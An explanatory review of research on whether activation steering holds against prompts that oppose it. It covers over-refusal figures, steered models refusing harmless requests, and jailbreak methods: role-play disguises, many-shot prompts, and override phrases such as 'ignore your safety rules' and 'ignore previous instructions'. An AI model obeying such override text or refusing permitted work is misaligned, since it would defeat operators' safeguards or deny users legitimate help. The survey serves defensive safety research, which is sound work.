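# Activation steering against opposing instructions in the prompt

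## Two ways to control a model, and how they come into conflict

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the text it is reading. The more familiar method is to write an instruction. For example, a company that wants a cautious assistant can put an instruction to be cautious at the top of every conversation. An operator can use both methods together, for example to make the model refuse requests for help with a crime. But anyone who can type into the conversation can write text that encourages the opposite behaviour, and researchers disagree about how well steering works against such text.

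Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most academic groups study it on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Almost all the evidence comes from these models, in sizes from 2 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

### Tokens, layers and messages

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. For every token it holds a list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something new and combines it with its input, so earlier work carries forward, and the last layer's output determines the next token (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*). This running list is called the residual stream, and its contents at one layer, for one token, are called an activation.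 Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

Layers also move information between tokens. When the model is about to write the first word of a reply, the activation at that position depends on the whole conversation so far. This is how a user's sentence affects what the model does.

The model receives the conversation as one long string of tokens. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that software called the chat template joins the messages and puts special marker tokens around each to identify its source. The system message comes first and holds the operator's instructions, which the user normally does not see. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. The format does not prevent a user message from contradicting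 the system message, and only training gives one priority over the other. Researchers call this priority the instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes from the simpler ability to follow an instruction at all. An attack on a model's safety can be described as a conflict within this hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's instruction meant to override a system-level instruction to be safe.

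### What a written safety instruction does

A prompt defence is a written instruction, usually in the system message, that asks for the same safe behaviour as the steering. Prompt defences work, but unevenly. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three on eight open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters, using 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones built around the same verbs ("How to construct a false narrative", "How to construct a sturdy bridge"). Without a safety prompt, one early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions. Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2 reduced that to 20%, but a shortened version reduced it only to 55%. The Llama 2 chat model complied with none of the harmful questions, with or without a safety prompt, but the official prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions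 from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues then found that the models' activations already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt, and that adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. Instead, the prompts shifted the activations for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal.

Behavioural evidence from more recent models supports this. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt. They analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well someone tells two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Setting aside variation due to other factors, the family of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in readiness to refuse and 8% in telling unsafe requests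 from safe ones. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open-weight models.

A written instruction also changes a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) run the same reply through a model with and without the instruction in front of it, and treat the difference in activations as the prompt's own steering. In Llama 3.2 3B, with a prompt that asked for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), this steering was strong at some tokens of the reply and almost absent at others. By contrast, most activation steering is equally strong at every token where it is applied.

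### Making and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that, when added to a model's activations, makes some behaviour more or less likely. The usual recipe takes four steps. The researcher gathers examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, runs them all through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first. The result is a difference in means:

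v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

While the model is writing a reply, a few lines of code then change the activation h at that layer:

h becomes h + strength × v

The remaining layers process the altered activation as they would any other. The steering strength is a single number, which papers write as alpha, lambda or m. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

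The method dates from 2023, when *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* made its vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so everything except the choice should cancel in the subtraction. Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 stock openings of a refusal or a compliant answer to get 10,000 contrasts, and used the axis along which the two groups varied most instead of the difference in means. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews these and other methods and settles on the difference in means as the simple, well-supported option.

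Anyone who uses the recipe still has to decide several things that the formula leaves open.

The effect of steering depends a good deal on the layer where it is applied. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) report in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that steering at a badly chosen layer either does nothing or turns the output into nonsense, and that the layers that work are near the middle of the network.

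Researchers choose token positions twice, once to make the vector and once to apply it. Panickssery and colleagues read activations at the answer letter and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Other groups average over the tokens of whole replies, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) treats how to average as an open choice that needs its own study. Two vectors labelled "refusal" can therefore point in different directions. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the direction depends on the groups of examples, the positions and the normalisation rule.

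Steering has no effect if its strength is too low and damages the text if it is too high. Panickssery and colleagues tried larger multipliers but abandoned them because human readers and an automated grader both found the writing worse. In Lambert's example, a vector for "evil" makes the model's advice slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5, while at 2.5 the model produces extreme and harmful content with apparent enthusiasm. Strengths can't be compared directly across papers, because the same strength gives a bigger push when the vector is longer.

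### A worked example

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. The refusing examples average (3, 1) and the complying ones (1, 1), so the steering vector is v = (2, 0). A harmful request produces the activation (0.5, 2), which is on the complying side. Steering with a strength of 1 changes it to (2.5, 2), which moves the first number most of the way to the refusing average, and the model refuses.

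An opposing prompt is any text in the context that pushes toward the behaviour the steering should prevent. Suppose one moves the activation to (−1.5, 2) before the steering is applied. The same steering then moves it to (0.5, 2), where it was with neither steering nor an opposing prompt, so the model complies.

Steering still moved the activation by 2 in this example, as it had before. It would seem to help if we compared the steered model with an unsteered one under the same opposing prompt, but it would seem to fail if we compared it with the steered model without that prompt. Doubling the strength would restore the activation to (2.5, 2), but the doubled vector would also act on every other prompt. A harmless question at (1, 1) would move to (5, 1), far past the average refusal.

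This arithmetic holds only loosely for real models. Panickssery and colleagues combined steering with system prompts that asked for the opposite behaviour, and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour on 50 test questions. For corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or modification), steering raised the figure from 0.57 to 0.83. With the contrary system prompt, the steered model reached only 0.59, almost the original level, as in the example. But without steering, the contrary prompt lowered the score by only 0.04, so it seems to have weakened the effect of steering more than it added an opposing effect of its own. For refusal, the contrary prompt made little difference, and the steered model scored 0.86 without it and 0.83 with it.

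### Other ways to edit an activation

The weakness in the example comes from adding a fixed amount regardless of the activation's existing value. Marshall and colleagues criticize plain addition for this and present two alternatives.

One is to project the direction out, which means subtracting the activation's component along v. In the two-number example, (0.5, 2) and (−1.5, 2) both become (0, 2), which removes the opposing prompt's effect along that direction. Researchers mostly use this to remove a behaviour. But zero is an arbitrary value. The complying examples average 1 on the first number, so zero does not represent "ordinary compliance" or anything else in particular. In one model with a different architecture, Marshall and colleagues found that projecting out produced gibberish.

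Their own method sets the component to a known value by removing it, putting back the complying average, and then adding the steering vector at the desired strength. With a strength of 1, both activations in the example become (3, 2). On Llama 3 8B, this made the model's refusal rate depend mainly on the strength and much less on the prompt, with nearly equal rates for harmful and harmless prompts at strengths slightly above one or slightly below zero. However, at full strength the model also refused a harmless request to list things to consider before a career change. Activation capping is a gentler method that edits an activation only when its component along the chosen direction leaves a set range. None of these edits changes a prompt's effects along other directions or in layers after the edit.

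The other family of variants applies the vector only when a condition is met. Lee and colleagues compare the activation with a second vector that represents, say, harmful requests, and add the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. They did this because unconditional steering makes a model refuse everything. A small Qwen model with the refusal vector switched on would not name two countries that use the euro. But harmless requests can also meet the condition. *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied the method to mathematics problems, found that they fell inside the region that triggers refusal, and recorded 0% accuracy on two standard maths tests for every model it tried. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, use a trained classifier as the switch and report that their steering does no better than printing a fixed refusal whenever the same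 classifier fires. With either kind of switch, an opposing prompt can also work by keeping the switch off, so that the steering vector is never added.

### Where the opposition comes from

Opposing prompts work in at least three ways, and a defence that copes with one need not cope with another.

The simplest kind of opposing prompt is a direct contrary instruction, often a single sentence. It openly names the behaviour and tells the model to do the opposite, as in the negative system prompts in the Llama 2 experiment or a user's message saying "ignore your safety rules".

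Disguised requests are harder to deal with. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and many jailbreaks hide the request in a story, a code or a form to fill in. Role-play is a common method, in which the user assigns the model a character and sets a scene where that character would answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied how such disguises affect activations in three families of model by comparing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form. The activations at the tokens of the request still distinguished harmful from harmless, even when the jailbreak succeeded, but the distinction faded at the tokens just before the reply begins. When Chowdhury and colleagues added back the missing part of the activations there, the model refused again. The signal of harm was present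 in the request but failed to reach the point where the reply starts, which suggests that steering at that point could restore it.

A many-shot prompt holds dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant does the unwanted thing, followed by the real request. It exploits in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains. More examples make the harmful answer more likely. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability falls as a power law in the number of examples, with no sudden threshold.

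Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the same process in the activations of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They put increasing numbers of harmful examples before the same harmful request. After one example, the request's activation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved progressively farther away at 2, 4 and 8 examples, and at 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues liken the attack to adding vectors one after another. Their plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it can show the drift but not everything else that changed. If this picture is roughly right, an attacker can strengthen the push against a fixed-strength steering vector by pasting in more text. A long conversation may have a similar effect without an attacker.

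### Counting failures in both directions

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under an attack. This rate is hard to interpret without a baseline measured without the attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful prompts, first unmodified and then rewritten with eleven kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one, possibly because they recognised the prompts as jailbreaks and refused for that reason, or because the automated grading made errors.

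Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives two reasons. Some collections of "harmful" prompts contain harmless requests, so a model that answers an innocuous question about politics can add to the count of successful attacks. Automated judges also make mistakes at different rates for different systems.

A model can also trivially bring its attack success rate down to zero by refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer might ask when a program freezes. Steering toward refusal is especially prone to this error, and so are prompt defences,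 as the Llama 2 figures showed. A steered model's attack success rate is close to uninformative without the over-refusal rate at the same steering strength.

The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent commercial models consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a widely used set of questions for detecting over-refusal. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests, the range was 15.2 to 45.2%. In commercial systems, a refusal may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. On another hard set, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself declined a further 6.2%.

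Researchers hold three views on what happens when a prompt opposes steering. The first is that steering is harder to override than written instructions, because a user can counter instructions with more text but can't undo an edit to the activations that way. The second is that steering and prompts act on a single scale, so enough of either will cancel the other. The third is that steering vectors are unreliable and fail on many inputs even when no prompt opposes them.

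## The view that steering holds where written instructions give way

On this view, an opposing prompt can defeat a written safeguard but not steering, because a user of a hosted model can only send it text. A written safeguard is text in the same context as the user's messages, so a later message can tell the model to disregard it. A steering vector is outside the context. The operator's software adds it to the model's activations regardless of what the conversation contains, and a user's message cannot turn that software off.

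Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) make this argument in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. They want to stop competitors from training cheap copies of a model on its answers, so they steer the model toward odd styles, such as dense jargon, whenever the operator suspects copying. A competitor could cancel a written style instruction with another instruction, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that such text has "no direct access" to the steering. To illustrate, they used a system prompt that forbade jargon and demanded elementary-school English. When they requested jargon in writing, the model followed the system prompt and worked out a babysitter's pay in plain words. When they steered for jargon instead, the model used jargon anyway. They give only one example of each method, and the two replies seem to answer different problems. The steered reply is also barely readable, with phrases like "pecuniary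 remittance", and the printed passage contains no arithmetic.

### The weak step

The premises about access are true of hosted models, though anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the steering code. The weak step is inferring that text can't undo the vector's effect because it can't remove the vector. Every word in the context can change the activation that the vector is added to. In the two-number example earlier, the opposing prompt cancelled the steering exactly, and the user didn't need access to the vector or even to know it existed. After the edit, later layers also still attend to the conversation, so they can restore some of what the edit removed.

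Whether steering holds therefore depends on how far opposing text can move the activations and how strongly the operator can steer before the output becomes incoherent. Opposing text can also outweigh a written instruction, but an instruction has an extra weakness, because a short "ignore the above" can stop the model from acting on it at all, which nothing a user types can do to a vector. This suggests a narrower claim, that opposing text has to outweigh steering but can cancel an instruction without outweighing it. Testing this requires a prompt and a vector that target the same behaviour, each measured with and without an attack.

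### Training a vector in two directions

The strongest evidence comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which ran this kind of comparison on four of Google's open-weight Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Steering had a poor record against prompting at the time. The usual benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tests whether a method can work a given concept into a model's replies. On two sets of concepts for the 2-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means vectors scored 0.297 and 0.178, while written instructions scored 0.698 and 0.731.

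Wu and colleagues blamed the way researchers trained their vectors and proposed Reference-free Preference Steering. This method trains a vector on 72 examples per concept, each with an instruction, an ordinary reply and a reply that includes the concept. In one example, the concept is online gambling and the instruction is to name minor noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The ordinary reply lists the houses, and the concept reply compares their fortunes to card decks and roulette tables. A language model wrote the concept replies using the *AxBench* template, with instructions to work the concept in "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

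Training adjusts the vector to satisfy two preferences. When the vector is added to the activations, the model should find the concept reply more probable than the ordinary one. When the vector's direction is removed from the activations, the order should reverse. In symbols, with c for the concept reply, o for the ordinary reply and |c| and |o| for their lengths in tokens:

With the vector added: D₊ = (b₊ / |c|) × log p(c) − (1 / |o|) × log p(o)

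With the direction removed: D₋ = (b₋ / |o|) × log p(o) − (1 / |c|) × log p(c)

Loss = −[log σ(D₊) + log σ(D₋)], averaged over the examples

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as D₊ and D₋ rise. The probabilities are those of the edited model, and dividing by length avoids penalising long replies. The weight b₊ is the unedited model's log-probability for the ordinary reply minus its log-probability for the concept reply, with a minimum of 1, so training pushes harder on concept replies that the unedited model would hardly ever write. The weight b₋ reverses the subtraction and is usually 1, because the unedited model rarely gives the concept reply the higher probability.

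The method is "reference-free" because nothing in its loss keeps the steered model close to the original. An earlier two-sided method did keep them close, and Wu and colleagues objected that steering usually produces behaviour to which the original model would give low probability. On the Gemma 2 models, the earlier method's vectors scored between 0.17 and 0.22, while Wu and colleagues' vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.89. Prompting still did better on three of the four concept sets.

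To remove the direction of a vector w, they use this formula:

h becomes h − [max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²] × w

The product h · w is positive when the activation points toward the concept, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. This operation projects out w as described earlier, but leaves the activation unchanged when its component along w is negative. Suppose w = (2, 0) stands for writing in capitals. A mild hint to use capitals produces the activation (0.5, 2), and an insistent demand produces (3, 2). Both become (0, 2), so the demand has no more effect along this direction than the hint.

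That would partly repair the weak step. But Wu and colleagues used the formula only in training. When they tested suppression, they added the vector with a negative strength, which subtracts a fixed amount. With a strength of −1, the mild hint ends up at (−1.5, 2) and the insistent demand at (1, 2), which is still on the side of capitals. Their results therefore apply to the kind of steering that text can in principle outweigh.

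### Scoring a reply

*AxBench* gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2. The concept score measures how well the reply includes the concept, the instruction score how well it does what the user asked, and the fluency score how well it reads. A language model acts as judge. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A single low score sharply lowers the harmonic mean. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly or by answering fluently and leaving the concept out. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, used five to pick the best steering strength and reported the score on the other five.

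The suppression measure replaces the concept score with 2 minus that score, so a reply gets full marks for the concept part when the concept is absent. Unlike an attack success rate, this measure does not reward a model for refusing everything, because refusals lose points on the instruction score.

### What happens when the user says to ignore the instructions

The first suppression test included no attack on the defence. The user asked for a reply containing the concept, and either a written instruction or a steering vector was meant to keep it out. Prompting performed better than steering on all four models, scoring 1.297 to steering's 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B.

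For the second test, Wu and colleagues switched to 20 rules that were more mechanical, such as using only capital letters, adding at least four hashtags or responding only in Spanish. The defence had to stop the model from following the rule. The user's message now asked for the forbidden format, called the model unsafe and told it to ignore instructions to the contrary. The researchers placed the written defence before the user's message in one version and after it in another. They chose the steering strength using results without the attack, so they did not tune the steering to the attack.

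Suppression scores on the 20 rules:

| Model | Defence | No attack | Under attack | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompt before the request | 0.769 | 0.427 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompt after the request | 0.815 | 0.171 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Steering | 1.104 | 0.870 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompt before the request | 0.774 | 0.275 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompt after the request | 0.815 | 0.135 | 83% |
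| Gemma 3 27B | Steering | 0.960 | 0.734 | 24% |

The 1.297 from the first test and the 0.427 here come from different sets of rules, so comparing them doesn't show that the attack turned a win for prompting into a loss. On these 20 rules, steering was already ahead of both prompts in the two larger models before the attack, and the attack widened its lead. The last column is better evidence for the view, since it compares each defence with its own result before the attack. Steering also lost some of its effect, as expected if text can counteract a vector.

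The prompt placed after the request did worst, which is surprising because the last instruction a model reads often has an advantage. The wording of the attack probably explains this result. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the user tells the model to ignore "all the following instructions" against the format, and the appended prompt comes after that command.

Prompt defences also lost more of their score in larger models. When the prompt came before the request, the loss was 8% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 39% for the 9-billion one, 44% for the 12-billion one and 64% for the 27-billion one. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an instruction to ignore its instructions. Steering does not depend on that ability, and its losses showed no such trend, ranging from 15% to 24% at the better of the layers tested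 in each model. The two smaller models belong to the older Gemma 2 family and had a much shorter limit on their replies, which complicates the comparison across sizes. But the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models share a family and a limit, and the prompt defence was still weaker in the larger one.

Whether steering withstood attack better than a written instruction depended heavily on the layer. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering scored 0.808 under attack at layer 10 but 0.557 at layer 20, well below the 0.774 of the prompt placed before the request. In the 9-billion-parameter model, steering scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the score of that prompt in the same model.

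### Two hundred bad examples

Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot prompts on Gemma 3 12B, each containing up to 200 questions with answers that broke the written defence, for instance by ending in a string of hashtags. Their printed example begins with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and ends with one to ignore any that follow.

As the number of examples in the attack grew, steering protected the model much better than a written instruction placed before the examples, but only about as well as one placed after them. This may be because the examples put a lot of text between the early instruction and the reply, while the late instruction comes right before the reply.

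The length of the prompts also limited the steering. The vector acted only on the last 100 tokens before the reply and on the reply, so the model could still use unsteered information from nearly all the bad examples. Steering the whole prompt might have worked better, or it might have damaged the writing.

The appended prompt had its own drawback, because the model tended to repeat it. When asked how to wrap a present, the 27-billion-parameter model began its answer with a statement that it would use lower case. Such repetition matters to an operator who wants to keep the system prompt secret, and a vector avoids this problem because it contains no text to repeat.

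### From formatting rules to harmful requests

The rules in these tests concern harmless features such as hashtags, which are very different from the behaviour that safety steering targets. Simple programs checked most of the rules, and some checks were crude. A reply counted as passive if it contained one passive verb, and as following the double-line-break rule if it had one blank line between paragraphs. Steering did well on Spanish, emojis and exclamation marks, and poorly on passive voice, past tense and line breaks. Wu and colleagues suggest that features which rarely appear in the model's ordinary replies give the training more to learn from. This may or may not apply to behaviour such as helping with a crime.

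The attack was also aimed at written instructions, and "Ignore all the following instructions" refers to nothing when the only defence is a vector. Nobody in these tests knew about the steering and looked for wording that would work against it. Informed attackers are a harder test, and the experiments on refusal include some.

In a test closer to the safety case, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*) gave Gemma 2 9B harmful requests covering nine kinds of unsafe content and 48 jailbreaks. Without any defense, the model responded safely to 70.4% of them. Two written safety instructions, each placed where it worked best, raised this to 78.7% and 75.6%. Steering with the difference in mean activations between safe and unsafe answers raised it to 91.5%, and a refined version that kept only selected features of the activations raised it to 95.8%.

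These vectors had an advantage over the prompts because they came from example answers, which the prompts lacked. So Wang and colleagues also turned the prompts themselves into vectors. They put the written instruction in front of a single space, recorded the activation at the space, and subtracted the activation for a space alone. The resulting vectors again protected the model better than the prompts they came from. This is a good test of the argument because the vector and the prompt use the same words. But an operator can multiply a vector, unlike a prompt, so some of the gain may come from applying the instruction more strongly.

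Their explanation is that a prompt's influence can fade as it passes through the layers, while steering acts directly at a chosen layer. They also found that steered models attended more to the harmful question inside the jailbreak. That fits earlier work in which successful jailbreaks drew attention away from the question, but the correlation doesn't establish that the extra attention caused the refusals.

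The safety rate can be misleading when steering is very strong. Above a strength of 5, the share of safe responses reached 100%, but fluency dropped sharply. When Wang and colleagues steered toward harmful answers with a strength below −8, the share also rose back to 100%, because the model produced harmless, repetitive tokens. The harmonic mean in *AxBench* would have scored such replies near zero. At the normal strength, fluency was intact, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7% to 71.7%. None of their side-effect measures counted over-refusal, so the 95.8% may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

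### When steering overrides what the user asked for

An ordinary user request can also oppose steering. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied this in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made difference-in-means vectors for five pairs of programming languages or libraries, such as Python and C++ or the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn. They used half the prompts to choose the steering layer and the other half for testing. In the hardest condition, the prompt explicitly asked for one member of the pair while the vector pushed toward the other.

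When steered toward one library, a model told to use another often wrote code for the first, though nothing in the prompt asked for it. Steering toward common choices such as Python, NumPy and PyTorch usually overrode the request, while steering toward rarer ones such as Boost, Seaborn and CuPy was weaker and less consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B showed the strongest effects and the largest gap between common and rare targets, and the effects in Llama 3.1 8B were more moderate.

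The models' defaults probably account for much of this. When a prompt mentioned neither option, they nearly always chose the common one. Steering toward Python when the prompt asks for C++ therefore pushes the model toward its default, while steering the other way has to overcome it. If the same holds for safety, steering toward refusal should be easiest in models whose training already inclines them to refuse, and hardest in models that seldom refuse, where it would be most useful.

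This experiment supports only part of the view. Rahman and colleagues showed that a vector can override a request, but they did not test a written instruction in place of the vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction would have done worse. They also checked only which language or library the code used, not whether the code worked. In a separate test without a conflicting request, they raised the strength of the plotting-library vectors in CodeGemma 7B. Control improved at first, but then the code became repetitive or incomplete.

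### Can steering make the system message win?

Operators might want the model to give the system message priority whenever a user contradicts it, which is more general than having a vector for each forbidden behaviour. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B to do this.

Zeng collected prompts with two incompatible demands, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user message that asks for fewer than five. A simple classifier could predict from activations fairly early in the network which demand the model would obey. The model seldom favoured the system message. When Zeng traced how much each demand contributed to the first word of the reply, the system's demand contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. When both demands were in the user's message and one came with the claim that most professionals follow it, that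 demand contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of cases.

Zeng therefore built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on the system-user conflicts from the average on the majority conflicts. If the vector captured whatever made the model follow the demand favoured by the majority, adding it might also make the model follow the system message.

Steering did not restore the system message's priority. In one test, the system message asked for at least ten uses of the word "like" in an explanation of linear regression, and the user asked for fewer than two. The reply used the word 4 times at a steering strength of 2. At a strength of 8 it used the word 20 times, which satisfied the system message. Zeng then swapped the demands. Still at strength 8, the model wrote "like" 339 times in a string of nonsense, although the system message now asked for fewer than two.

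Zeng concludes that the vector strengthened instruction-following in general, whichever role gave the instruction. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of prompts and random vectors of the same length sometimes changed the replies too. In a test of word limits, the vector shortened answers whether the request for a short answer came from the system message or the user. A vector that pushed the model toward short or repetitive text would produce much the same results, and under either explanation the vector did not determine whose instruction the model followed.

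Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) got much better results in a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, by editing the KV cache instead. This cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model reads as it writes a reply. For each token, it holds keys, which help determine how much attention the token gets, and values, which carry the information that the model then uses. The method first finds the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) where the user's conflicting words contribute more to the reply's first token than the system's words do. In those heads, it multiplies the values for the system's words by 3.5 and those for the user's words by 0.25. The model then writes its reply from the edited cache.

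Steering raised the share of replies that followed the system message from 4–18% to 70–92% on three models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the system message instead included an extra sentence saying the model must always follow the constraint, the share reached at most 32%. Zeng and colleagues found that this sentence hardly changed which attention heads favoured the user's words, which may be why it helped so little.

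The edit requires specifying which words are in conflict. A simpler version treats the whole system message as one side and the whole user message as the other. It usually worked about as well, but in one setting it reached 49% where the precise version reached 79%. The simpler version also suppresses the question the user is asking. On a standard test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 66.1% to 57.6%. A much gentler suppression of the user's words lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to the system message from 6.8% to 60.6% on one set of conflicts.

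This technique differs from adding a vector for some behaviour, and it supports a different conclusion. It makes the model follow the operator's text, so it can only enforce what that text covers. But it does show that access to the model's internals can make a written instruction effective when more writing could not.

Extra training can also help a written instruction hold. On tests in which users try to hijack the model or extract its system prompt, the cache edit raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 15.2 to 39.1, while one training recipe raised it to 85.5. The same recipe reached only 20.7 on Qwen2.5 7B, so training is not a reliable fix. But how easily a written instruction gives way depends partly on how the model was trained, and the advantage that Wu and colleagues measured could be smaller in models better trained against such attacks.

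## The view that steering and prompts trade off on one scale

A steering vector and a prompt may act on the same quantity inside the model, in which case enough of either will cancel the other. Wu and colleagues' results are compatible with this view. Their vectors withstood the attack better than written instructions did, but still lost 15 to 24% of their score. If steering and prompts do share one scale, such a loss is normal, and the useful question is how much text offsets a given steering strength.

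Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues give the most exact version of this view in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). They treat the model as if it held a belief about which character it should play, such as a psychopath or a neutral assistant. Example exchanges in the prompt supply evidence for one character, and steering changes how probable that character was before any evidence. Their formula, which has four fitted parameters, predicts how many examples it takes to change a steered model's behaviour.

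### Deriving the formula

The formula is written in log-odds. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds L are the logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to L = 0. The standard sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

An L of 2 gives 88%, an L of −2 gives 12%, and an L of −6 gives about 0.2%.

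Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, becomes addition when beliefs are written as log-odds. The log-odds after reading the prompt equal the log-odds beforehand (the prior) plus an evidence term. This term is the logarithm of how many times more probable the prompt would be if the model's character were psychopathic than if it were not.

Each example in which the assistant answers as a psychopath adds to the evidence, but the total grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. By the power law for many-shot prompts, the negative log-probability of the nth answer falls roughly as A/n^α, so later examples add less. Summing this over N examples gives approximately A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α), or g·N^(1−α) for short. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so four times as many examples supply twice the evidence. This slower growth is an empirical correction,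 since Bayes' rule alone would not produce it.

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation h at the steered layer:

L = w·h + constant

Adding the steering vector v with strength m changes h to h + m·v, which raises L by m × (w·v). This amount does not contain h, so a given strength shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. Writing a for w·v, and b for the log-odds with no steering and no examples, the full formula is:

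L = a·m + b + g·N^(1−α)

The paper's printed equations include a minus sign in some steps and omit it in others, but this version, with the standard sigmoid, matches the published curves. A positive m pushes toward the behaviour and a negative m pushes away from it. For a trait that safety training suppresses, such as psychopathy, b is well below zero.

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change to the prior because its size doesn't depend on the prompt. This is an interpretation, since the arithmetic would be identical if steering counted as a fixed amount of extra evidence, and no measurement of behaviour could distinguish the two. An experiment can, however, test whether the terms add.

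### How many examples cancel a steering vector

The unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than not when L rises above zero. Setting L to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 6² = 36 examples without steering. Steering away from the behaviour with m = −1 raises the bracket to 8 and N* to 64, and m = −2 raises them to 10 and 100. The table shows the probability of the unwanted behaviour for these values.

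| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

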